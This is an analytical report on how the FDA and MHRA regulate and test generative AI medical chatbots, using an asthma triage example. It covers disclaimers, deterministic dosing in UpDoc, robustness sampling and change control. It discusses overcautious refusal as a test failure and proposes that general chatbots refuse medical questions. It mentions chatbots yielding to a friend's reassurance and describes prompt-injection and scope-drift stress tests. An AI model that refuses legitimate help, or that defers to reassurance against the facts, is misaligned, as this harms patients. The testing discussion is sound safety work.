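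A more basic problem is that a notice shown below every answer can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one, however well it is worded. The person with asthma sees "AI can make mistakes" below both "be seen tonight" and "you can wait until Monday". A user who becomes more sceptical of both might seek help despite being told to wait, or stay at home despite being told to go, probably depending on what they were hoping to hear.

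### "Talk to your doctor" on a Friday evening

Many chatbots end their medical answers by suggesting that the user consult a doctor. Companies might hope that this turns advice into mere information. The FDA addressed the point in its August 2026 discussion paper, but summaries differ on how firmly. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies bring devices to market, reports that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive output less directive. Hall Render reports that the phrase "may not" make the output less directive, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency as still considering the matter. The FDA seems to lean towards ignoring the phrase without having adopted a position.

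The FDA's reasoning comes from a possible new way of assessing risk, which would rate each function on how independently it directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. A score for someone's future risk of heart disease is information, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs action. Many outputs fall in between. Hall Render explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend".

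"You can wait until Monday" contains neither of those words and sounds relaxed, but it is advice to a particular person on what to do about a dangerous illness. It belongs near "go to the emergency department tonight" on both scales.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that starts with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. A label that calls the product educational could be accurate for the first reply but not for later ones. The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

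"Talk to your doctor" is also a problem for the person with asthma because it is Friday evening and their doctor's surgery may not open again until Monday. Someone who follows the suggestion literally will wait all weekend, which is the mistake the product needed to prevent. The phrase is useful only with a time frame, and adding one makes it advice about urgency.

The FDA has yet to turn any of this into policy. Patients, health care providers and device companies sent it hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

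### "You may have" and "you have"

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tested similar questions on two real products in its AI Airlock programme, where companies and regulators work through difficult cases together. On 5 February 2026 it held a workshop on intended purpose with people from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups. The workshop report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, came out in June. It records the delegates' opinions and isn't MHRA policy.

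One of the products was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and drafts notes and letters for the clinician. Its manufacturer has declared it a Class I device. It is hard to say when it stops documenting a consultation and starts contributing to the diagnosis. Delegates also worried that clinicians who find the notes accurate may stop checking them, even though those checks are one of the product's main safeguards.

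The other product was Nu, a health coach from the digital health company Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool, not a medical device. Numan plans for Nu to explain customers' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu might become a device once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed it could. They found the current rules unclear on small differences in wording, such as telling a user they are anaemic rather than that they have low iron.

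The delegates thought the phrasing of a model's output helps determine whether the product is a device. They regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice if it tells the user something new, but not "You may have this disease", which leaves the decision with the user. They thought a product that gives such advice would probably be a device, regardless of its manufacturer's stated purpose or any disclaimer.

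The distinction makes some sense, since a definite diagnosis gives the user less reason to seek another opinion. But it is a poor basis for regulating a language model, which may switch between the two phrasings from one run to the next. A company could also instruct its model to say "may" everywhere without making it any safer. The report's own account of existing concepts is also stricter. For products used by lay people, an indicative diagnosis may count as allowing "direct diagnosis", and "you may have this disease" looks very much like one.

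The distinction does not help with urgency. The output "You may be having an asthma attack, but it can wait until Monday" is suitably tentative about the disease, but its advice to wait is dangerously wrong.

Delegates wanted a product's real function and risks to determine whether it is a device. In the United Kingdom, the decision now depends instead on the purpose stated in the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. Delegates considered simple disclaimers insufficient to keep a product within its purpose and preferred technical guardrails. A manufacturer could restrict answers to a list of approved uses, switch off diagnostic answers in a non-clinical tool, or direct users to a professional when they report something dangerous.

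The delegates also worried that if a regulated product keeps refusing to answer, users may lose interest in it and turn to a general chatbot that doesn't refuse. MHRA reports no data on how many people would do this, but the worry is reasonable, because the general chatbot is usually on the same phone. The delegates proposed that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice. They didn't say who could enforce this, and device law gives a regulator little power over products that aren't devices.

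### A chat that doesn't choose the dose

UpDoc, an American app for adults with type 2 diabetes, uses a much stricter limit than a guardrail. Patients can talk to it, but the conversation doesn't determine their treatment. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025 through the 510(k) route, as substantially equivalent to an insulin calculator called d-Nav, which patients operate with a keypad.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains how the app works:

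1. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, by speaking or through a connected meter.
3. Software calculates the next insulin instruction from those data and the clinician's settings.

The cloud software has two parts, a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a Clinical Service. The company mentions a language model, but the FDA's summary doesn't. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* compared the FDA's record with a patent in which a language model conducts the conversation and fills in predefined data items, while a clinical algorithm calculates the dose. The law firm Steptoe describes UpDoc in the same way.

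Suppose a clinician has set a target of 80 to 130 and a rule that adds two units of insulin if the average of recent readings is above that range. A patient on 20 units has been averaging 160. They might tell the app "still around one-sixty", or add that their wife thinks this is fine. If the software records 160 in both cases, the new dose is 22 units in both, because the formula doesn't take the wife's opinion as an input.

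Wording can still cause errors when the software converts speech into data. If it transcribes "one-sixty" as "one-sixteen", it will calculate the wrong dose, however consistent the calculation is. Symptoms are harder to record correctly than numbers. A patient who feels "a bit wobbly before lunch" may have low blood glucose, and recording "no symptoms" could lead to more insulin when they need less.

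The company describes several built-in protections against this in a summary published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025). The app doesn't interpret or diagnose symptoms. If the patient reports one that the clinician's protocol covers, the app follows the protocol, which may mean changing the dose or locking the system. If the protocol doesn't cover the symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. No adjustment can exceed 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. The clinician also decides how often the dose can rise, at intervals of 3 to 10 days. Repeated decreases prompt the clinician to review the case.

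UpDoc did no clinical testing for the submission. It supplied software and cybersecurity tests, and studies in which patients and clinicians showed they could carry out the critical tasks safely. Neither FDA document gives an error rate for turning a patient's words into data, the figure that would best show how much wording matters in this design.

### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

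On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had the first FDA-cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA still had not authorised one.

The decision summary largely explains the conflict. The FDA cleared a dose calculator that lets users enter data by speech or typed conversation. It also approved a plan for future changes, on condition that the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same data always give the same dose. Nothing in the summary suggests that the agency assessed a language model's medical judgement. By the company's account, an authorised American device already contains a language model, but the FDA hasn't authorised one to decide what a patient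 should do. The spokesperson and the company can both be right if the spokesperson meant devices that generate medical advice. A small doubt remains because Innolitics had to assume that the announcement referred to the December clearance, though Steptoe treats the announced and cleared products as the same.

Products that would rely more heavily on generated text are at an earlier stage. RecovryAI's app for patients has a breakthrough designation but not an authorisation. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have the same status for tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has also admitted some generative products to a pilot scheme that lets companies sell them without prior authorisation while collecting real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

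In Europe, Prof. Valmed's controlled database limits the chatbot's sources rather than its calculations. This should reduce invented facts, but it doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, because a retrieval system normally searches using the user's question, and rewording the question may bring back different passages.

### The same design for asthma

UpDoc's division of labour could also work for a product that advises on urgency. Let *w* be the user's message and *x̂*(*w*) the facts that the software records from it. A general chatbot computes its advice directly from the words, while the narrowed product applies a fixed rule *f* to the recorded facts:

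general chatbot: advice = *g*(*w*)

narrowed product: advice = *f*(*x̂*(*w*))

The narrowed product must give the same advice whenever two messages lead it to record the same facts, so wording can affect the advice only by changing what the software records.

A hypothetical app asks how often the user needs their reliever inhaler, how often they woke last night and how long they have been short of breath. Its rule, invented for this example, is that anyone who needs the inhaler more often than every four hours should be seen tonight. All three asthma messages contain "every three hours", so all three should lead to "tonight". The rule doesn't use the friend's opinion or the mention of Monday.

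The design also lets the app read the facts back, as in "You need your inhaler every three hours. Is that right?", so the user can correct a mistake. The app can also withhold advice until the user has answered every question. Bean and colleagues found that users often left necessary facts out of their first message, and a general chatbot may not ask for them.

Fixed rules also have flaws. They treat all patients who give the same answers alike, even if one has an unusual history that the app never asks about. If a rule's threshold is wrong, the error affects every patient. But clinicians can read the rule and argue about it before the product goes on sale, which they can't do with the probabilities inside a language model.

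### What narrowing costs

A product limited to a narrow use has to turn some people away, and it will sometimes turn away people it should help. An UpDoc patient who mentions a sore toe might find the app locked if the clinician's protocol doesn't cover toes. This is probably worth it for insulin, since a new symptom can be a sign that a higher dose would be dangerous, but it would be maddening in a product for everyday health questions. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper would count excessive refusal as a failure in tests of whether a product stays within its scope.

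The difficulty is worse for a filter on top of a general model, because most messages aren't emergencies. Suppose an asthma chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 describe a real emergency. Its filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 messages. About 84% of its urgent-care notices are then false alarms, and users may learn to ignore them as they ignore disclaimers. The company could make the filter less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 1%, or 99 messages. But if the filter then catches only 80 emergencies, it misses 20 instead of 5. The missed cases may well include people who played down their symptoms or repeated a friend's reassurance.

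Making general chatbots refuse every medical question, as the workshop delegates wanted, would cause the same problems on a much larger scale. People would lose harmless help, such as an explanation of a word in a test report. The chatbot would also have to identify medical questions, and "Can I leave this until Monday?" looks like one only if earlier messages mention breathing.

Narrowing also limits who can have the product. UpDoc is available only on prescription, and a clinician has to configure it for each patient. An asthma app built the same way could give this person consistent advice, but only if a clinician had set it up before the Friday they became short of breath.

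## How can a product that accepts any question be tested before sale?

Before sale, a manufacturer has to show that its device is safe enough for the stated use. For most devices, the manufacturer lists what could go wrong and tests for each item. Both steps are harder when the device accepts free text, because nobody can list all the ways people might describe two days of breathlessness.

### From a stated use to a list of hazards

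ISO 14971, the standard that ranks warnings below safe design, also sets out how a manufacturer should find the risks in the first place. For an invented app that tells adults with asthma how soon to be seen, the steps would look like this:

1. Define the intended use and the misuse that the company can foresee. Parents, for example, will type in their children's symptoms.
2. List the hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone. The reply "you can wait until Monday" is harmless to someone with a mild cough but not to someone whose attack is getting worse.
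3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability.
4. Reduce the risks, then use a policy set in advance to judge whether the remaining ones are acceptable.
5. Monitor the device in use, and return to the earlier steps when something new turns up.

Suppose the app wrongly tells 2% of users with a dangerous attack to wait, and 2% of the users wrongly told to wait die as a result. The risk of death is then 0.02 × 0.02, or 4 in 10,000 users with a dangerous attack. If the company's policy allows 1 in 100,000, it has to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.05%. The error rate is hard to estimate before launch because it depends on how many users mention a friend's opinion or ask about Monday, and the company can only guess how its users will write.

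### Working backward from what the model can do

In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that language models disrupt this order, even when trained on medical data. Their example is an imaginary tool for family doctors, who upload a patient's chest X-ray and notes and then type a question. The provider intends the tool to support referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms.

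One doctor asks the tool to check an X-ray for suspected lung cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, using the patient's notes. The tool answers both, so in practice it covers lung disease in general, although the provider assessed it only for cancer. A doctor who already suspects an abscess may leave out details that point to another diagnosis, and the model's answer will reflect the pattern in the details it receives.

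The risks are also hard to rank and reduce. If the tool sometimes invents symptoms that the notes don't mention, the provider can't estimate how often this will happen across every possible question, so it has to rank the error by severity alone. Assuming the worst makes the tool look too unreliable to use, while treating invention as a mild and unavoidable flaw understates the danger. Extra training with human feedback can remove the errors that reviewers notice, but it may leave subtler ones and make the tool better at tasks outside its stated use.

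Onitiu and colleagues also expect the tool to learn new symptoms and diseases once doctors are using it. This seems the weakest part of their argument, because a model's internal settings normally stay fixed between updates. Doctors are more likely to discover abilities that the model had from the start but the provider never tested.

Their remedy is to "walk backward". The provider starts with a rough idea of the use, explores what the model can do with a particular kind of task, and works back to a statement of intended use that the findings support. It has to establish which questions the model can handle and how users need to phrase them. It must also decide which remaining errors are tolerable for which tasks, and which risks it can monitor only once many people are using the product.

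The asthma company might find that its model gives consistent advice when users say how often they need their inhaler, but not when they only ask whether they can wait. It could then make the app ask about the inhaler first, and limit the intended use to users who have answered.

This is a sensible way to find a product's limits before writing its label, and Onitiu and colleagues present it as an addition to the MDR's process. But it applies only to models that a provider has developed or adapted for medicine, and it requires information from whoever built the underlying model. It also gives no rule for deciding when a provider has explored enough phrasings. Telling users how to phrase their questions might work for trained doctors, but probably not for someone using a phone while short of breath.

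### What the FDA has put forward

The FDA has been discussing the same problem with outside advisers since 20 November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, the committee recommended that evidence before sale cover repeatability, reproducibility, the severity of errors, and the rates of errors and invented content. It also wanted stress-test results. It accepted that companies might struggle to supply all this if they had built on someone else's foundation model.

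AdvaMed, which lobbies for device manufacturers, argued that the FDA already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market, as Al-Faruque reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (2025). The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that interact with patients. Experts called for a distinction between products that consumers buy directly and those that a clinician prescribes and oversees, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

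The discussion paper followed on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and the FDA left open whether existing law permits the approaches it describes or Congress would have to grant new powers. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but those for controls after sale may need new authority.

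Formal FDA policy on generative AI devices could take years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual product decisions, and it may do the same for generative AI.

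### A grid for risk

The two ratings that the FDA is considering, for independence and harm, form the axes of a grid. Independence has four levels:

- It provides information without directing anyone.
- It directs someone to act.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely by itself.

Potential harm ranges from limited to severe. Innolitics reports that hydrocortisone for poison ivy is one of the FDA's low-risk examples. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, or on how to adjust a long-acting insulin dose, ranks as high-risk even though it is only text. Greater independence doesn't always mean greater risk. A system that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke.

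A product's rank also depends on who uses it. The FDA may distinguish between patients and clinicians, and that distinction could extend to generalists and specialists. The law firm WSGR explains that a product that only reports a measurement may also rank high if its users can't check the number. The asthma app would rank near the chest pain example because it gives instructions that its user can't check, and an error could be fatal.

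Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971. One axis corresponds to severity and the other to probability, since a wrong output is more likely to do harm when nobody is supervising. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the output is wrong, which the grid doesn't measure. An app that changes its advice because of a friend's opinion has the same position on the grid as one that doesn't, just as both would be in the same class under Europe's Rule 11.

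Covington notes that the FDA also hasn't explained which functions count as devices, how much evidence it would expect for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

### Ten things to test

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing devices, similar to how doctors are assessed. Doctors pass exams, work under supervision and face reassessment later, rather than being examined on every case they might meet. The FDA's approach draws partly on academic proposals to license clinical AI, but adapts them to device law. Before sale, a device would undergo benchmarking (large numbers of standard tests without patients) and clinical confirmation under more realistic conditions.

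Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, from which a company would choose according to its product's intended use and risk:

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | How soon the device escalates as a case develops, whether it reassures too readily, and errors in both directions |
| Staying in scope | Whether users can push it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses too much |
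| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, missed diagnoses and conclusions that come too early |
| Working with numbers | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, pressure on the user and over-reliance |
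| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of information and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy |
| Acting as an agent | Safe plans, errors in other software, and human checks before irreversible steps |

The last element applies only to products that plan and carry out several steps themselves. All the tests would use the finished product, not the foundation model alone. A high exam score for the model wouldn't show whether the asthma app's filter flags "can't catch my breath" as a sign of danger.

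The FDA would expect companies to set their test methods and pass marks in advance, and to base the scoring on clinical guidelines or have experts validate it. It would also expect the graders to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Another language model could do the grading if it met the same standard.

Public test sets are convenient but have known faults. A model may have been trained on the questions, scores may have risen too high to separate good products from mediocre ones, and the questions may not resemble real use. The FDA therefore asks whether outside bodies could maintain secret test sets.

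The comparison with doctors is weakest on wording. An exam works for doctors partly because a doctor who recognises a severe asthma attack on paper will usually recognise it when a patient plays it down. The older models that Gourabathina and colleagues tested were less consistent than physicians when the wording changed, so a language model's correct answer to one version of a case is weaker evidence than a doctor's that it would get the other versions right.

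### Repeated runs, paraphrases and scope

The robustness element deals with wording most directly. To apply it to the asthma app, a tester might write ten versions of the Friday evening message, run each ten times, and do the same for 49 other cases, producing 5,000 replies. Repeating each version helps separate the effect of wording from chance. If one version produces "tonight" in nine runs out of ten and another in only three, the difference is probably due to the wording.

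A clinician would also have to check that the versions describe the same illness, as a physician did for Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Otherwise, the company might count a proper response to new facts as a failure.

The choice of versions matters even more. Innolitics mentions paraphrases and the order of information under robustness, but not remarks such as a friend's opinion. Such remarks have changed models' advice more than paraphrasing has, so a company could test hundreds of harmless paraphrases, pass, and miss the larger problem. The element on recognising danger helps somewhat, because it covers devices that reassure too readily. The FDA should explicitly ask companies to test the same case with and without the remark.

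The element on scope covers users who move a product outside its purpose, deliberately or not. Testers might disguise a forbidden request, make an emotional appeal, or hide instructions in a document the model reads (prompt injection). They might also start with a permitted subject and gradually move away from it. An asthma app that starts by discussing inhalers shouldn't recommend heart medication ten messages later. The company also can't pass by making the app decline everything.

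This scope test works only if the product is limited to certain questions. The asthma company can write one set of questions that its app should answer and another that it should decline, then count the mistakes. A company that offers to answer any health question would have few or no questions to put in the second set, so the test would reveal little about its product.

### Conversations that change direction

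Most of the tests described so far could use a single message and a single reply. The FDA is also considering tests of realistic conversations, which could detect whether a product gradually moves from giving information to giving advice.

Suppose the person with asthma sends four messages. They ask what a reliever inhaler does, then mention being short of breath, then say a friend thinks it is nothing, and then ask about Monday. They don't mention needing the inhaler every three hours unless the app asks. A tester who graded each reply separately might find every one reasonable. It is more useful to count how many messages pass before the app asks how often they use the inhaler and tells them to seek care tonight, which is close to the FDA's proposed measure of time to escalation.

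Long conversations also multiply the possibilities. If a user could reply in ten different ways at each of five points, there would be 100,000 different conversations, and a real user has far more than ten options. Testing only single messages would be a poor substitute for testing conversations, since framing had a larger effect in Yun and colleagues' four-turn conversations than in single messages.

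### What a thousand clean tests show

No company can test every message, so it has to test a sample and estimate the rest. Suppose the asthma app gives the right advice in 1,000 independent tests of dangerous attacks. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

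A perfect result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million such conversations. After *n* tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The company would need about 6,000 tests without a failure to support the error rate of 0.05% in the earlier example, and about 300,000 to support a rate of 1 in 100,000.

These figures apply only to dangerous asthma attacks. Testing a general chatbot would require separate samples for heart attacks, meningitis and every other emergency users might describe, and a new model could make the old results unreliable.

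The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the company ran 1,000 tests using 50 cases with 20 versions of each. If we assume, for illustration, a resemblance of 0.5 between versions of the same case, the formula for effective sample size makes those tests equivalent to about 95 independent tests. The limit then rises from 0.3% to about 3%. Testing different versions is essential for finding sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't replace testing different patients.

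Even a large independent sample can mislead if the testers don't write as users do. Let *q*ₖ be the share of users who write in style *k*, and *p*ₖ the failure rate for that style. Then

failure rate in use = Σₖ *q*ₖ*p*ₖ

Suppose the app fails on 0.01% of plain messages and 5% of messages that include a friend's reassurance, and that one user in ten includes it. The failure rate in use is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%, which is roughly 5,100 failures in a million conversations. But if all 1,000 tests use plain messages, there is about a 90% chance that the app will pass them all, and the company will report an upper limit of 0.3%. That limit holds for plain messages but is below the failure rate in use. If 100 of the 1,000 tests included the reassurance, the chance of the app passing them all would be only about 0.5%.

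Before launch, the company doesn't know what share of its users will mention a friend, but it could estimate this from a pilot study or from messages to a similar service. The FDA is also considering simulated patients, and asks how companies should allow for differences between artificial and real data. These differences are a serious problem for tests of wording, since simulated patients were a poor guide to real users in Bean and colleagues' study.

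### The average case and the worst case

The sampling calculation concerns the average case, meaning how often users will get bad advice. In worst-case testing, the tester searches for any wording that produces bad advice, however rare that wording is.

Two products with the same average accuracy can have very different worst-case accuracy. Suppose a company tests ten wordings of each case, and each wording gets the right advice in 95% of cases. If the errors fall independently, only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰) get the right advice for all ten wordings. If the errors all fall on the same 5% of cases, 95% do. When errors cluster like this, the company can look for the illness that causes them and perhaps exclude it from the intended use, but it has no similar way to exclude errors that depend on how users happen to word their questions.

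Worst-case results are also easy to misread. A failure shows that a dangerous wording exists but not how often people use it, and an unsuccessful search doesn't show that none exists. With enough effort, a tester could probably make any current chatbot fail, perhaps with a message that no sick person would write. A rule that no wording may cause an error would keep all these products off the market.

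A better requirement might combine the two kinds of test. The product would need a low failure rate across a realistic mixture of messages. For a limited set of the most dangerous cases, it would also have to give the right answer to every version that clinicians considered equivalent and that a patient might plausibly send. The three asthma messages would be good candidates for that set.

The FDA hasn't proposed any such threshold. Lenz objects that companies should derive their pass marks from design requirements, and the discussion paper doesn't explain how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Without them, a company can measure wording sensitivity accurately and still not know whether the result is good enough.

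A product that applies fixed rules to recorded facts is much easier to test. If the asthma app allows six answers about inhaler use, four about waking at night and five about how long the symptoms have lasted, there are 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations, and clinicians can check the advice for all of them in an afternoon. The company then needs to rely on sampling only to test the step that turns the user's words into those answers. Errors in that step are easy to recognise because the correct record is known.

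### From test questions to patients

Good benchmark results may not survive contact with real users, as Bean and colleagues' experiment showed. The FDA therefore proposes clinical confirmation as an additional step, and is considering five approaches. Innolitics lists them in increasing order of rigour and exposure of patients. The weaknesses in the table are judgements about the asthma app:

| Approach | How it might work for the asthma app | Weakness |
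|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The company runs old messages from real patients through the app | The patients can't answer the app's questions |
| Shadow deployment | The app processes live cases, but nobody involved in the care sees its replies | Nobody reacts to the advice |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors describe an illness to the app | Actors may give clearer accounts than sick people do |
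| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the app's replies in real cases | They may not know what the user left out |
| Prospective study | Patients use the app and researchers follow them, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare failures require very large studies |

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study, but the asthma app probably would, because only such a study would show whether a frightened person supplies the right facts, understands the answer and then goes to hospital. The study still couldn't replace benchmarking. If the failure rate is 0.3%, a trial with 1,000 dangerous attacks would be expected to produce only three failures, too few to reveal which words caused them.

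The FDA also has to decide what a device should be compared with. It has suggested a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or a median clinician in practice. It also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care people would get without it, including no care at all. For a tool that clinicians use, the test might cover the clinician and the software together.

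The choice of comparison could decide whether the asthma app passes. If, to use invented figures, the app sends 90% of people with dangerous attacks to hospital and a good telephone nurse sends 97%, the app looks unsafe. If only 70% of such people, at home on a Friday evening, would go to hospital without any advice, the app looks like a considerable improvement. The second comparison is defensible because many users have no nurse to ask, but using it alone would be a mistake. An app that does better on average could still harm people who would have gone to hospital without its advice to wait.

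The FDA is still considering how large these studies should be and whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

### What the comments ask for

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about who should do the testing and how precisely the FDA should define it.

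Business groups mostly want predictable rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea of two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that companies place similar products in the same position. The Chamber also fears that sharp steps between categories would encourage companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing the risk. It doesn't want the grid to become an unofficial new classification system.

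The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It would rather test particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs more urgent care, and record where the product works and where it doesn't. This would suit the asthma app. A company can test, in many wordings, whether the app escalates an asthma attack when it should, but the claim that it is "clinically competent" is too vague to test.

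The Chamber also objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default. It argues that a tool that collects points to raise at a future appointment is safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication, even if patients use both. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't make the asthma app less risky. The app informs an urgent decision and no qualified person reviews its output, and the Chamber would consider both factors.

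*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for testing before sale, because a clinic can't run 6,000 versions of an asthma attack through every product it buys and may not be able to see the system prompt. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products continue to work well, but that health care institutions should also vet them and use them responsibly.

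Lawyers have concentrated on what the FDA left out. Lenz points to the missing pass marks and also questions whether the new vocabulary helps, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation. Using the familiar terms would make the tests easier to fit into a manufacturer's existing quality system. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with tools that don't trigger device regulation until the FDA explains what it needs, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

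Some patient advocates object to the limits of device regulation. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants closer oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA's proposed tests would not apply to a general chatbot that isn't a device, even if more people with asthma used it than used the app that had passed every test.

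## What happens when the model or its instructions change after authorisation?

An asthma app that passes all its tests in March may be running on a different model by June. Regulators handle this through change control, the rules on which changes a manufacturer may make by itself and which need someone else's approval first. In the United States and the European Union, the manufacturer is usually the first to judge which kind a change is. It can do so only if it knows something has changed and can tell whether the change matters.

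### What can change, and who would know

Several parts of a chatbot affect its advice, and the manufacturer controls only some of them:

| Part | Who controls it | Would the manufacturer know of a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's developer, unless the manufacturer runs its own copy | Only if the developer announces it or the manufacturer keeps testing |
| System prompt | The manufacturer | Yes |
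| Retrieved documents | The manufacturer for its own library, outside publishers for web pages | Yes for the library, often not for web pages |
| Filters | The manufacturer for its own, the developer for any built into its service | Yes for its own, perhaps not for the developer's |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Usually the manufacturer, though some developers fix them | Usually, unless the developer changes a default |

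A change to one part can also stop another from working. Suppose the asthma app's filter adds an urgent-care notice whenever the model's reply contains the word "asthma". If a new model writes "your breathing" instead, the notice disappears, even though nobody has changed the filter. Similarly, a system prompt tuned for one model may work badly with its replacement.

### When a change needs a new American submission

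A device that reached the market through the 510(k) route needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it is a major change to the intended use (21 CFR 807.81). In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA turned this test into a series of questions. The manufacturer doesn't need a new submission if it is only strengthening cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, or only restoring the device to the specification that the FDA cleared. It probably does need one if the change:

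- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't effectively control;
- requires a new or different safeguard against such harm;
- could significantly affect clinical functions or performance that the intended use depends on.

The manufacturer answers these questions itself. If it decides against a submission, it records its reasons and keeps them for FDA inspectors.

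Correcting a spelling mistake on the asthma app's settings page wouldn't need a submission. Replacing the model that judges urgency almost certainly would, because the new model could tell a patient to seek care on Monday instead of tonight. Edits to the system prompt are harder to classify. Adding "Keep answers short" might make the model stop asking about the inhaler, even though the edit seems to concern only style.

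Almost any edit to a language model or its instructions could conceivably affect the advice it gives. A company that filed a 510(k) for every edit would spend much of its time waiting, since the FDA's goal is to decide within 90 days, excluding the time the company takes to answer questions. The company could skip filing altogether, but it would then be relying on its own guesses about which edits are harmless.

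### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

In December 2022, Congress enacted Section 515C, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, which lets manufacturers make a change without a new submission if it is consistent with a PCCP that the FDA has already authorised. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, so the FDA was accepting them before it had explicit authority.

A plan has three parts under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the guidance now in force. A plan for the asthma app might look like this:

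| Part | What the manufacturer provides | For the asthma app |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes it plans to make | A move to a later version of the same developer's model |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, validate and introduce them | Ten runs of every test message, with release only if the results meet set limits |
| Impact assessment | The likely effects of the changes | The new model may understand slang better but give in more readily to a friend's opinion |

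Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, as StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains. For example, the asthma company couldn't use this plan to start advising children. The guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers work out whether a change falls inside their plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

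Section 515C also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the company can't get a weak app cleared by promising that the next model will be better. If the app went through the 510(k) route, it must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the company to give notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan. Other companies may use only the original version as a predicate, not one changed under the plan. Otherwise, later products could be judged against a version that the FDA had never examined.

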